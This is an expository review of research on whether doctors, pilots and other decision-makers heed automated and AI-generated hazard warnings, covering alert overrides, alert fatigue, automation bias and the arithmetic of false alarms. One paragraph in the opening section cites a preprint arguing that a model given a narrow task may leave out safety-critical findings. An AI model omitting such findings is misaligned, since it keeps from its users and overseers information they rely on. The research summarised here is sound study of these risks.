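# Whether decision-makers heed hazard warnings generated by AI systems

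## What counts as a warning, and as heeding one

A hazard warning is a message from a system to a decision-maker that something harmful is present or likely. AI systems now send such warnings about infections in hospital patients, flaws in software, users who may be planning violence, and other AI systems that misbehave. The decision-maker is the person or body with authority to act, such as a doctor writing a prescription, an engineer with a queue of bug reports, or a company's leadership.

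Whether decision-makers heed these warnings is in dispute, and four answers have serious support. The first is that people will ignore them, because most warnings are false or useless and people respond less after seeing many of them. The second is that people will follow them too readily, relying on the machine's output instead of checking for themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The third is that people respond to how reliable a warning is, and act on the ones that usually prove right. The fourth is that the obstacle is the organisation, which may lack the procedure, the staff or the will to act on a warning that its own people believe.

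### Where warnings come from

The oldest kind of automated warning applies a fixed rule. When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software checks the order against a database of doses, allergies and known drug interactions, and displays a message if the order breaks a rule. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, studied such a system in the emergency department of a large Seoul hospital, where alerts appeared as a line of text that doctors did not have to answer. Anyone can look up why such an alert fired. But a rule covers only the facts its writers put into it, and Park and colleagues blamed the excess of useless alerts on rules that did not account for the individual patient's condition.

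A learned risk score comes from a statistical model that developers train on past records. The model assigns each new case a number, for instance the probability that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Someone then has to choose the score that triggers an alert. A lower cut-off misses fewer true cases but raises more false alarms. A hospital can measure both kinds of error by running the model on cases whose outcome it already knows. However, the doctor who receives the alert often cannot tell which facts produced the score.

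Language models, AI systems trained on text, can report a finding in ordinary sentences and give reasons for it. Readers can check those reasons, which they can't do with most risk scores. But a report may be unlike any before it, in which case nobody knows how often reports of its kind are true. A preprint, *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), argues that a model given a narrow task may omit safety-critical findings it would otherwise have reported, and that users who trust the model are poorly placed to notice. Its point about users draws on older automation research, including Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automating routine work leaves people to watch for the unexpected while eroding the skill they need to do it.

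### From warning to action

For a warning to have an effect, the decision-maker must notice it, understand it, believe it, have the power to act on it, and then act. Research on disasters and workplace accidents describes similar sequences. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) draws on studies of hurricanes, floods and earthquakes. In its model, people must first receive a warning, pay attention to it and understand it. When a tornado threatened Saragosa, Texas, for example, an English-language radio station broadcast the warning, which did not reach residents who listened to Spanish-language stations. People then decide what to do based on their views of the threat, the protective actions available, and the authorities and others involved, though circumstances may still help or prevent them from acting. *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach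 to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) adds motivation to the sequence, and in its model the process can stop at any stage.

People do not always take every step. Lindell and Perry observe that an extremely credible source can get immediate compliance without explanation. A less credible source that skips steps creates ambiguity, and recipients may then keep looking for information until it is too late to protect themselves.

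The power to act on a warning is easy to overlook. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight of AI systems in which intervention depends on understanding that action is necessary and having the control to carry it out. Under this framework, oversight fails when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. An analyst who believes a warning but cannot halt the system is in that position.

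A count of ignored warnings does not show why each one was ignored. Suppose that one nurse never saw an alert, another misread it, a third understood it but thought it wrong, and a fourth believed it but could not reach a doctor. All four cases would be recorded as an alert with no action after it. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, a study of 96 alerts about preventive care and chronic disease, scored a response 1 if the clinician took a clinical step such as placing an order, and 0 if the clinician acknowledged, deferred or dismissed the alert or did nothing. But the cases need different remedies. The nurse who misread the alert needs clearer wording, and the nurse who could not reach a doctor needs the authority to act. Rival answers about whether people heed warnings partly disagree about which step between receiving a warning and acting on it fails.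 Those who expect dismissal point to attention and belief, and those who blame the organisation point to power. Automation bias is a different sort of fault, since the person acts on the warning without first deciding whether to believe it.

### Overrides, compliance and reliance

To override a warning is to go ahead despite it, but researchers count overrides differently. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians and counted nonresponse, limited response and dismissal as overrides. Park and colleagues put the override rate at 61.9% in a study that used only the computer's log. When they later read patients' records, they found that many doctors had dropped an order after an alert and then entered the same prescription again within 48 hours. With those cases included, the rate was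 92.9%, although part of the rise may come from a change in the rule database and from their choice to study alerts that doctors often override.

Counting overrides can also overstate how often doctors ignore warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found "will monitor" among the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding an alert. A doctor who prescribes the drug but watches the patient more closely has taken the warning seriously, but the system still records an override.

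An override counts as appropriate when reviewers judge it correct because the warning was wrong or did not apply. The reviewers are usually clinicians who read the chart and compare the decision with guidelines. Their agreement is measured on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, but was only 0.28 among the reviewers in Seoul when they judged whether the doctor's response was right.

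A warning can be true or false, and heeded or not, which gives four outcomes. The counts in the table are from Park and colleagues, who sorted 382 alerts this way and could not classify six. They counted a warning as true if it was clinically relevant to the patient.

| | Decision-maker heeds the warning | Decision-maker overrides the warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning is true** | Success (13) | Failure to heed (15) |
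| **Warning is false or does not apply** | Needless or harmful action (8) | Appropriate override (340) |

The doctors responded appropriately in 92.4% of all cases, but in the same months they overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that mattered. The sample covers one department and 20 medication alerts picked because doctors often overrode them, so it is too narrow to show which figure is more typical of medicine.

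A high override rate is also different from alert fatigue, which is a decline in response caused by receiving too many warnings, or too many useless ones. Doctors who override nine in ten alerts both in the first week and a year later may have had poor alerts from the start. Ray and colleagues found that only one of the 22 reviews specified how to measure fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. They propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, but nobody has yet validated this measure.

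All these counts concern moments when a warning sounds, but the absence of a warning also informs what people do. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) separates compliance, which is acting when a warning sounds, from reliance, which is assuming safety when none does. Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), suggested that the two are distinct dimensions of trust.

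Setting an alarm to go off more readily tends to make people respond less to its alarms but rely more on its silence. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while a second display alerted them to aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment the alert produced as many false alarms as misses, and in the other it produced four false alarms for every miss. With the extra false alarms, the pilots complied less but did better at the steering task. That fits the prediction that people who expect few misses can leave the display alone while it is quiet. So the same person may dismiss alarms and rely heavily on their absence, and predictions that people will ignore a warning system and that they will trust it too much can both be true of one cockpit or hospital ward.

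### How often a warning is true

The share of warnings that turn out to be true is the positive predictive value. It depends on three quantities. The base rate, *p*, is the share of cases in which the hazard is present. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real hazards that set off a warning, and specificity, *c*, is the share of safe cases that correctly set off none. True warnings then make up *p* × *s* of all cases. False warnings come from the safe cases, 1 − *p*, at the rate 1 − *c*. Hence:

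positive predictive value = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*))

If a hazard is present in 1 case in 1,000, a detector with 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity will flag 99 of the 100 hazards in 100,000 cases, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 safe cases. Only about 2% of its 5,094 warnings are true. Raising sensitivity to 100% would add just one true warning, while raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the false warnings to about 100, so that roughly half of all warnings would be true.

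Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, pointed out that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no crash is coming, because crashes are rare. Laboratory studies can hide this effect by making the event to be detected common. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had students sort intact from defective items with the help of a red or green signal. The better of their two systems had a sensitivity and a specificity of 87%, and 82% of its red signals were correct, since 40% of the items were defective. If the same detector were used for a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 cases, fewer than 1 in 100 of its warnings would be true. Estimating how often a warning will be right therefore requires knowing how common the hazard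 is, as well as the developer's accuracy figures. For a hazard that has never occurred, the base rate is itself a matter of judgement.

### When a doubtful warning deserves action

A warning that is probably false may still justify action under the cost-loss rule, which is familiar from decisions about weather forecasts. Suppose a precaution costs *C* whether or not the hazard is real, and averts a loss *L* if it is. Without the precaution, the average loss is the probability of the hazard times *L*, so the precaution is worth taking when that probability exceeds *C* / *L*.

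If stopping a system costs $10 million and the harm would cost $10 billion, the threshold for stopping is a 0.1% probability of harm. Of the warnings from the detector in the example above, 98 in 100 are false, but each is still worth acting on, because ignoring one means accepting an expected loss of about $194 million to save $10 million. The detector's silence is also useful. The base rate of 1 in 1,000 equals the threshold, so without a detector the decision-maker would have no reason to prefer stopping to carrying on. When the detector is silent, the probability of harm drops to about 1 in 95,000, and carrying on is clearly right.

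The rule depends on accurate figures. If stopping would prevent only half the harm, the threshold doubles to 0.2%. If each needless stop makes the staff slower to respond next time, the true cost of stopping is above 10 million dollars. The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. A company that would itself bear only 100 million dollars of the harm has a private threshold of 10%, so it can be in its financial interest to ignore a warning that the public would want it to heed.

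If the same detector warned of a smaller hazard, one that does 10,000 dollars of damage and costs 500 dollars to prevent, the threshold would be 5%, and a decision-maker with no other information should override every warning. The same 100% override rate would be reckless for the 10-billion-dollar harm, even though the warnings are identical.

Decision-makers usually have information besides the warning. Douer and Meyer treat the person and the warning system as two detectors, each with imperfect information. In their model, an alarm should lower the amount of evidence the person needs from their own observation before acting. A doctor who has examined two patients may reasonably follow the alert for one and override an alert with the same score for the other.

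Labelling an override "appropriate" also doesn't settle whether it was wise. Reviewers who ask whether the warning was true will approve of 98% of the decisions to ignore the 10-billion-dollar hazard and class most of the stops as needless. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove either negligence or good sense, since most of the warnings may have been false and the stakes small, or the few true ones may have been among those overridden. Telling the two apart takes at least a judgement of each override and an estimate of what was at stake. Of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

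## The case that warnings will be dismissed: alert overrides in medicine

Doctors have worked with computer warnings for decades, and they dismiss most of them. Researchers in clinical informatics, the study of computing in health care, usually blame alert fatigue. Software designed to catch every risk raises an alert at the slightest one, so most of its alerts are useless to doctors. Doctors get used to dismissing them, and sooner or later they dismiss one that matters. If this account is right, warnings from AI systems are likely to be dismissed too, because many will go to busy people who already receive more alerts than they can read. But nearly all the evidence concerns medication alerts triggered by fixed rules, so it applies to alerts from machine-learning models, such as those for sepsis, only to the extent that doctors treat the two kinds alike.

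### How many alerts doctors override

The most closely studied alerts warn of drug interactions, in which one drug makes another more dangerous or less effective. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 16 studies, found that doctors overrode about 90% of these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that had not passed peer review, found a lower pooled rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in the studies it pooled ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so neither average reliably predicts the rate at a particular hospital.

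Across all types of medication alert, Poly and colleagues found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. One researcher, Diane Seger, co-authored 14 of the 23 studies they reviewed, so the review relies heavily on the work of a single group.

The rate also depends on which alerts researchers count. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) gives the lowest figure, 46.2%, which covers six types of alert. Becker's Hospital Review, a trade magazine, reported 73.3% from the same study, counting only alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs.

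In an earlier outpatient study by the same group, the software checked 2,004,069 medication orders and raised 157,483 alerts, about one for every 13 orders. Prescribers overrode 82,889 of the alerts (52.6%).

Hospitals in other countries report similar or higher rates. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) counted 4.4 million alerts in Saudi Arabia, of which prescribers overrode 95%, with no recorded reason in 37.7% of cases. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) observed prescribers on three English cardiology wards, who overrode 69% of 199 alerts. Studies in different countries and with different methods therefore find that prescribers override most alerts, and the exceptions report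 rates only just below half.

### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

Alert fatigue could arise from cognitive overload or desensitisation. In cognitive overload, doctors receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, so they miss the useful alerts among the useless ones. In desensitisation, an alert loses its effect as doctors get used to seeing it. A hospital should respond to overload by cutting useless alerts, and to desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

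Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the effects of workload and complexity from those of repetition. They used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year.

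Ancker and colleagues tested for overload by comparing clinicians. If overload was reducing acceptance, clinicians who saw more patients, had more complicated patients, or received more useless alerts should have accepted a smaller share of their alerts. There were over a million alerts, too many to review individually, so the researchers used repeats as a proxy for useless ones. They defined a repeat as the same alert shown to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

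Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. A clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would therefore be expected to accept 14% with one more reminder per visit, and just under 10% with two more. The rate was a further 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but weaker, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate had little room to fall.

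To test for desensitisation, the researchers tracked the monthly acceptance rates of reminders introduced during the study. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, acceptance should start high and then steadily fall. Of the six reminders with enough data, only one, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, showed an early peak followed by a drop. Acceptance probably dropped because some patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

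This is weak evidence against desensitisation, because the test covered only six reminders and no drug alerts, the kind doctors override most. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study of a different kind of alert, which asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

The overload result has problems too. Dismissal can cause repeats as well as result from them, because a reminder that a clinician ignores may return at the next visit, while acting on it removes the reason to repeat it. Clinicians can also have good reasons to dismiss repeats. After clinicians had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its later appearances for the same patient. If the patient's condition had not changed, the later alerts concerned a decision they had already made. Ancker and colleagues also acknowledge that an influential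 earlier review found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

Doctors' own accounts give more support to overload as an explanation. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Gani and colleagues, 2025) brings together nine studies of general practitioners, five of them British. One doctor described a screen with "a box here, a box there, a box everywhere". Another said that after working through three or four of the six or seven reminders on the screen, they would leave the one about anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, because it would take another five or ten minutes of the consultation. This doctor left the reminder for lack of time, not because they judged it wrong. Ancker and colleagues' yearly counts of patients and visits would not detect this kind of pressure, and their records contained no measure of it.

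The same interviews give reasons not to count every dismissal as a failure. One general practitioner thought that even an alert dismissed at once was useful because it prompted a moment's thought. Another already knew many of the warnings from earlier alerts. Both doctors would have high override rates, even though the alerts had done some good. Others gave reasons unrelated to tiredness. They doubted that the advice was accurate, or wanted to see the clinical trial behind it before trusting a computer.

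### Overriding as good judgement

The main objection to the view that warnings will be dismissed is that doctors are right to override most alerts. Dismissing useless alerts quickly leaves doctors more time for patients. Allergy alerts are the clearest example. According to AHRQ PSNet (2019), a US government site that summarises research on patient safety, clinicians in a study of more than 150,000 drug-allergy warnings overrode 81% of them in hospital and 77% outside it. Independent reviewers judged more than 96% of those overrides appropriate. Often the records list an allergy to a drug that the patient has since taken without harm.

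The pattern is similar for alerts about maximum doses. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* describes a study in intensive care, where insulin triggered the most overridden maximum-dose alerts and reviewers judged almost 90% of the overrides appropriate. The Seoul alerts that Park and colleagues reviewed also fit this pattern, since most were irrelevant to the patient.

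In an outpatient study of 157,483 alerts, prescribers overrode 52.6%. Reviewers checked a sample of 600 overrides and judged an average of 53% appropriate, a result often cited as evidence that many overrides are justified. If the sample is representative, the other 47% were inappropriate, and prescribers wrongly dismissed about one in four of all alerts.

The average also hides large differences between types of alert. The first two columns of figures below are the study's results as Poly and colleagues report them. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate. It estimates the share of all alerts of that type that prescribers wrongly dismissed.

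| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Poor kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |

If prescribers were filtering alerts well, reviewers would approve nearly all their overrides, whatever the override rate. Reviewers did approve nearly all overrides of allergy alerts, but only about one in eight overrides of kidney alerts, which warn that a patient's kidneys may not clear a drug safely. Yet prescribers overrode both kinds at almost the same rate, so they dismissed alerts that deserved attention about as readily as those that did not.

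The figure for interactions needs more caution. Another study in Poly and colleagues' review covered outpatients over the same years, 2009 to 2011, and shared several authors with this one. Its reviewers judged 68.2% of interaction alert overrides appropriate, compared with 12% here. Across the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Differences in the alerts explain some of this spread, but reviewers also write their own criteria for each study. The high kappa values in Poly and colleagues' review show that two reviewers usually agree when they apply the same criteria, but this agreement does not make the criteria comparable across studies.

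### Whether wrong overrides harm patients

Patient outcomes are a better test of an override. Only five of Poly and colleagues' 23 studies compared overrides with later adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by a medicine. All five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm. The most detailed study followed patients in six intensive care units at one American hospital and recorded 16.5 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The people who judged whether a patient had been harmed did not know how the override had been rated, so the rating could not have influenced their judgement. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an adverse event were about six times higher when the override was inappropriate.

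These results show that reviewers can pick out the riskier overrides, which is evidence that not all overrides are sensible. They are weaker evidence of how much harm the overrides caused, because in 52 of the 56 events the patient's illness could have been responsible instead of the drug, and the study counted an abnormal heart tracing as an injury even if the patient felt nothing. An earlier study at the same hospital, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), found seven adverse events in a sample drawn from more than 47,000 overridden alerts. Most overrides in intensive care therefore do the patient no detectable harm, though a drug given after a wrong override is more likely to cause injury.

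Further evidence is needed to show that heeding the alerts would have prevented the injuries, since a doctor who heeds an alert may switch to a worse drug or leave a condition untreated. The direct way to test this is to compare patients whose doctors receive alerts with patients whose doctors do not. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review that searched for such comparisons up to the end of 2024, describes the effect on patients as unproven. Of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, only five looked at clinical outcomes.

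The objection therefore shows that a 90% override rate doesn't prove that doctors ignore danger. A narrower version of the dismissal view still holds. Doctors dismiss most alerts, often correctly, but they also dismiss a substantial number that reviewers think they should have heeded. For some types of alert, reviewers think most of the dismissals were wrong.

### Fatigue as an explanation

The evidence that fatigue causes doctors to wrongly override alerts is much weaker than its place in the literature suggests. Only one of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined specified how to measure fatigue. The reviews most often reported the number of alerts, in 12 reviews, and the rates at which doctors overrode or accepted them, in 10 reviews each. Researchers have thus measured how many alerts doctors receive and how many they dismiss, and have mostly assumed that fatigue connects the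 two.

Some definitions of alert fatigue make it impossible to test whether fatigue causes overrides. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review, includes high override rates in its definition of alert fatigue, so a high override rate cannot also be evidence that fatigue causes overrides.

Ray and colleagues suggest a rough test using the outpatient study. If fatigue were the main cause of overrides, doctors would override all types of alert at similar rates, and the most relevant type would have the most wrong overrides. The rates varied widely, from 24.4% for alerts about a drug and a related class of drugs to 85% for suggestions of a cheaper or preferred substitute. Allergy and kidney alerts had nearly identical override rates, which fits the fatigue pattern, but the other types did not fit it. Ray and colleagues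 propose that doctors may instead underestimate the danger of interactions, or that the interaction alerts may be badly designed.

The remedy depends on why doctors override alerts. If they are tired of drug interaction alerts, the software should raise fewer of them. If they misjudge the danger, raising fewer alerts would not correct the misjudgement and might remove some true warnings. Making the severity clearer would then do more good.

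Some doctors also dismiss alerts without ever having been worn down by them. In hospital interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician said the alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved". Override logs do not show whether a clinician never relied on the alerts or once trusted them and stopped. The difference matters because fatigue from existing alerts would make doctors more likely to dismiss warnings from a new source, such as an AI system, from its first day, however good it was, while distrust of a particular product might not carry over to another one.

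The finding that doctors override most medication alerts is well supported by logs and direct observation. The lack of a measure of alert fatigue doesn't affect that finding, but it weakens the prediction that people will tire of any frequent warning. Few studies have tested that hypothesis with a baseline and a follow-up.

### Whether better alerts get a better response

Several results suggest that doctors don't dismiss alerts out of habit alone, and that improving the alerts could change how they respond. In a retrospective study of 50,788 interaction alerts, clinicians were more likely to accept alerts with higher severity levels. In the intensive care study described above, prescribers overrode at least 83.6% of the alerts about allergies, interactions, doses and kidney function, but only 2.3% of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. The researchers thought that the alerts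 for older patients might have been the most specific to the individual.

The same hospital originally used its own software, which staff had tailored to make the alerts specific. Prescribers in intensive care overrode 74.4% of its kidney alerts, and reviewers approved only 27% of those overrides. The hospital then bought a commercial system without that tailoring, and the number of alerts of all kinds rose about fivefold. Many of the new kidney alerts concerned routine supplements such as potassium and were clinically unimportant. Prescribers overrode 97.1% of the new system's kidney alerts, and reviewers approved 87.5% of those overrides. Prescribers did respond to the fall in quality by overriding more, but even when the alerts were better, they dismissed three in four, mostly wrongly. Supporters of the dismissal view can fairly say that tailoring did not solve the problem.

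Responses to alerts also depend on when they appear and who receives them. One participant in the hospital interviews described opening a patient's record for a specific purpose and quickly dismissing an unrelated alert. The general practitioners in Gani and colleagues' review objected to pop-ups that blocked the notes until they responded. They preferred colour-coded levels of risk and wanted a say in which alerts appeared. In Ancker and colleagues' records, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts, though both groups rarely did (0.9% against 0.2%). The difference remained after adjusting for how complicated the patients were. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or may rely more on the software because they have less training in pharmacology.

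Short of blocking an order outright, the most common proposal is to remove useless alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff retired irrelevant alerts, which means that acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%. Acceptance can rise this way without any pharmacist changing a decision. If pharmacists accept seven of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will accept seven of 50, or 14%. Fewer interruptions are a benefit in themselves, but to show that pharmacists had become more attentive, researchers would have to compare responses to the remaining alerts before and after the others were removed.

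## The case that warnings will be followed too readily: automation bias

Psychologists who studied pilots in the 1990s worried that crews would let the computer decide for them, unlike doctors who click past drug alerts. If the same happens with AI warnings, people will act on false ones and stop looking for hazards the system has not reported.

### From the cockpit to a general theory

By the 1990s, airliners' computers could navigate, work out fuel-efficient routes and diagnose faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of such aircraft fly scenarios in which trusting the automation could lead to errors. They saw the bias as using the computer's cues as a shortcut, so a pilot can trust the computer and still avoid the bias by continuing to check the instruments that might contradict it.

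When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Pilots also shut down an engine because of a false fire message, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Someone who has done that may sincerely recall other signs of a fire, so asking people whether they checked a warning is a poor way to find out.

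Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this link only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and which was very reliable but not perfect. The other half had only the flight instruments, yet their response rate was far higher, Aviation Today reported. The volunteers were not pilots, but the result is hard to explain unless the aid changed how people watched the instruments.

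In a later study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong automated directive, and as likely to miss an event that the automation had failed to report. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directives but no better at noticing what the automation had missed.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) offers a single model, based on attention, for automation bias and complacency, the failure to keep watch over a machine that usually works. Researchers had mostly treated the two separately. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Someone with too much to do has reason to focus on the tasks that no machine is doing for them. According to slides from a talk hosted by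 NASA, the more of a task a machine takes over, the larger the gain when it works and the larger the trouble when it fails, because its operators have lost track of the situation.

### When no warning comes

Researchers divide the mistakes people make with automated aids into two kinds. An error of commission is acting on a false warning, as the pilots did when they shut down the engine. An error of omission is missing a hazard because the aid gave no warning.

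Commission errors can be grave, since a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine has created a hazard. But they usually lead only to a needless precaution, and a false alarm at least draws attention to its subject, so someone may discover the mistake in time. An omission error allows the full harm to occur, and a decision-maker who takes the absence of a warning to mean that all is well has nothing to prompt a second look.

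A little arithmetic shows when this makes a warning system worse than none. Let *h* be the share of hazards that staff would find by their own checks, and *s* the detector's sensitivity. Once the detector is in place, suppose staff go on checking only a share *k* of the cases in which it is silent. If they act on every warning, and if the hazards the detector misses are no harder for people to spot than the rest, then:

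share of hazards that nobody catches = (1 − *s*) × (1 − *k* × *h*)

If staff find 80% of hazards unaided and a detector finds 70%, the two together miss only 6%, provided staff keep checking every case the detector doesn't flag. If staff stop checking those cases, 30% of hazards are missed, compared with 20% before the detector was introduced. Staff must check at least 42% of the unflagged cases to do better than they did alone. A detector that finds 99% of hazards does better than these staff even if they never check unflagged cases, although it then misses 1% where the pair could have missed 0.2%. These figures assume that staff and detector miss hazards independently. Hazards that are hard for the machine to spot are often hard for people too, so the pair would probably miss more than calculated here.

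Not every omission error is a sign of bias. A good detector's silence is evidence of safety, so a decision-maker who requires stronger signs of danger before overruling it is reasoning correctly, even though they will occasionally miss a hazard. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a wrong attitude that training could correct. People miss hazards through several mechanisms when an alerting system is silent, and training or new procedures do not address all of them. This is consistent with the crews who learned about automation bias but still missed events the system did not report.

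### Nurses and radiologists with a wrong prediction

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods ran the most direct recent test involving hazard predictions, which Ohio State University reported in *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). In a simulated remote-monitoring task, 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each worked through ten patient cases and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient was heading for an emergency. Every case showed vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. Some also included an AI system's percentage prediction of an emergency, some included AI notes on the relevant data, some included both, and some included neither.

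Participants scored higher the more they worried about patients in danger and the less they worried about the others. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate predictions reduced it by more than 100%. A drop of more than 100% makes sense if participants ended up more worried about the safe patients than about those in danger, which is worse than not being able to tell them apart.

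The information needed to catch the mistake was on the screen. In some cases even the AI system's own notes on the data did not support its prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, and participants followed the prediction anyway. Rayo said the bar "swept everything else away". Gaube and colleagues argue that catching an AI system's errors depends partly on how detectable they are, and these errors were detectable. However, nearly all the participants were students, and experienced nurses might have been less likely to follow the mistaken predictions.

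*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
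|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. According to the review, the suggestions did not come from a working product, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI system.

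Deference depends on how hard a system's output is to check, as well as on experience. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to corroborate. It cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

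### Doctors given wrong advice by language models

A doctor who receives a diagnosis suggested by a language model must choose whether to check it, much like someone who receives a hazard warning. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial in which trained doctors should have been able to spot the model's mistakes, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors, recruited from hospitals and other institutions in Pakistan, had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

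Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the raw gap on the others was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation may be larger still.

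However, both groups in the trial had the model, so the gap between them combines the harm of being misled with the loss of the help that the other group received. Separating the two effects would require a third group working without the model.

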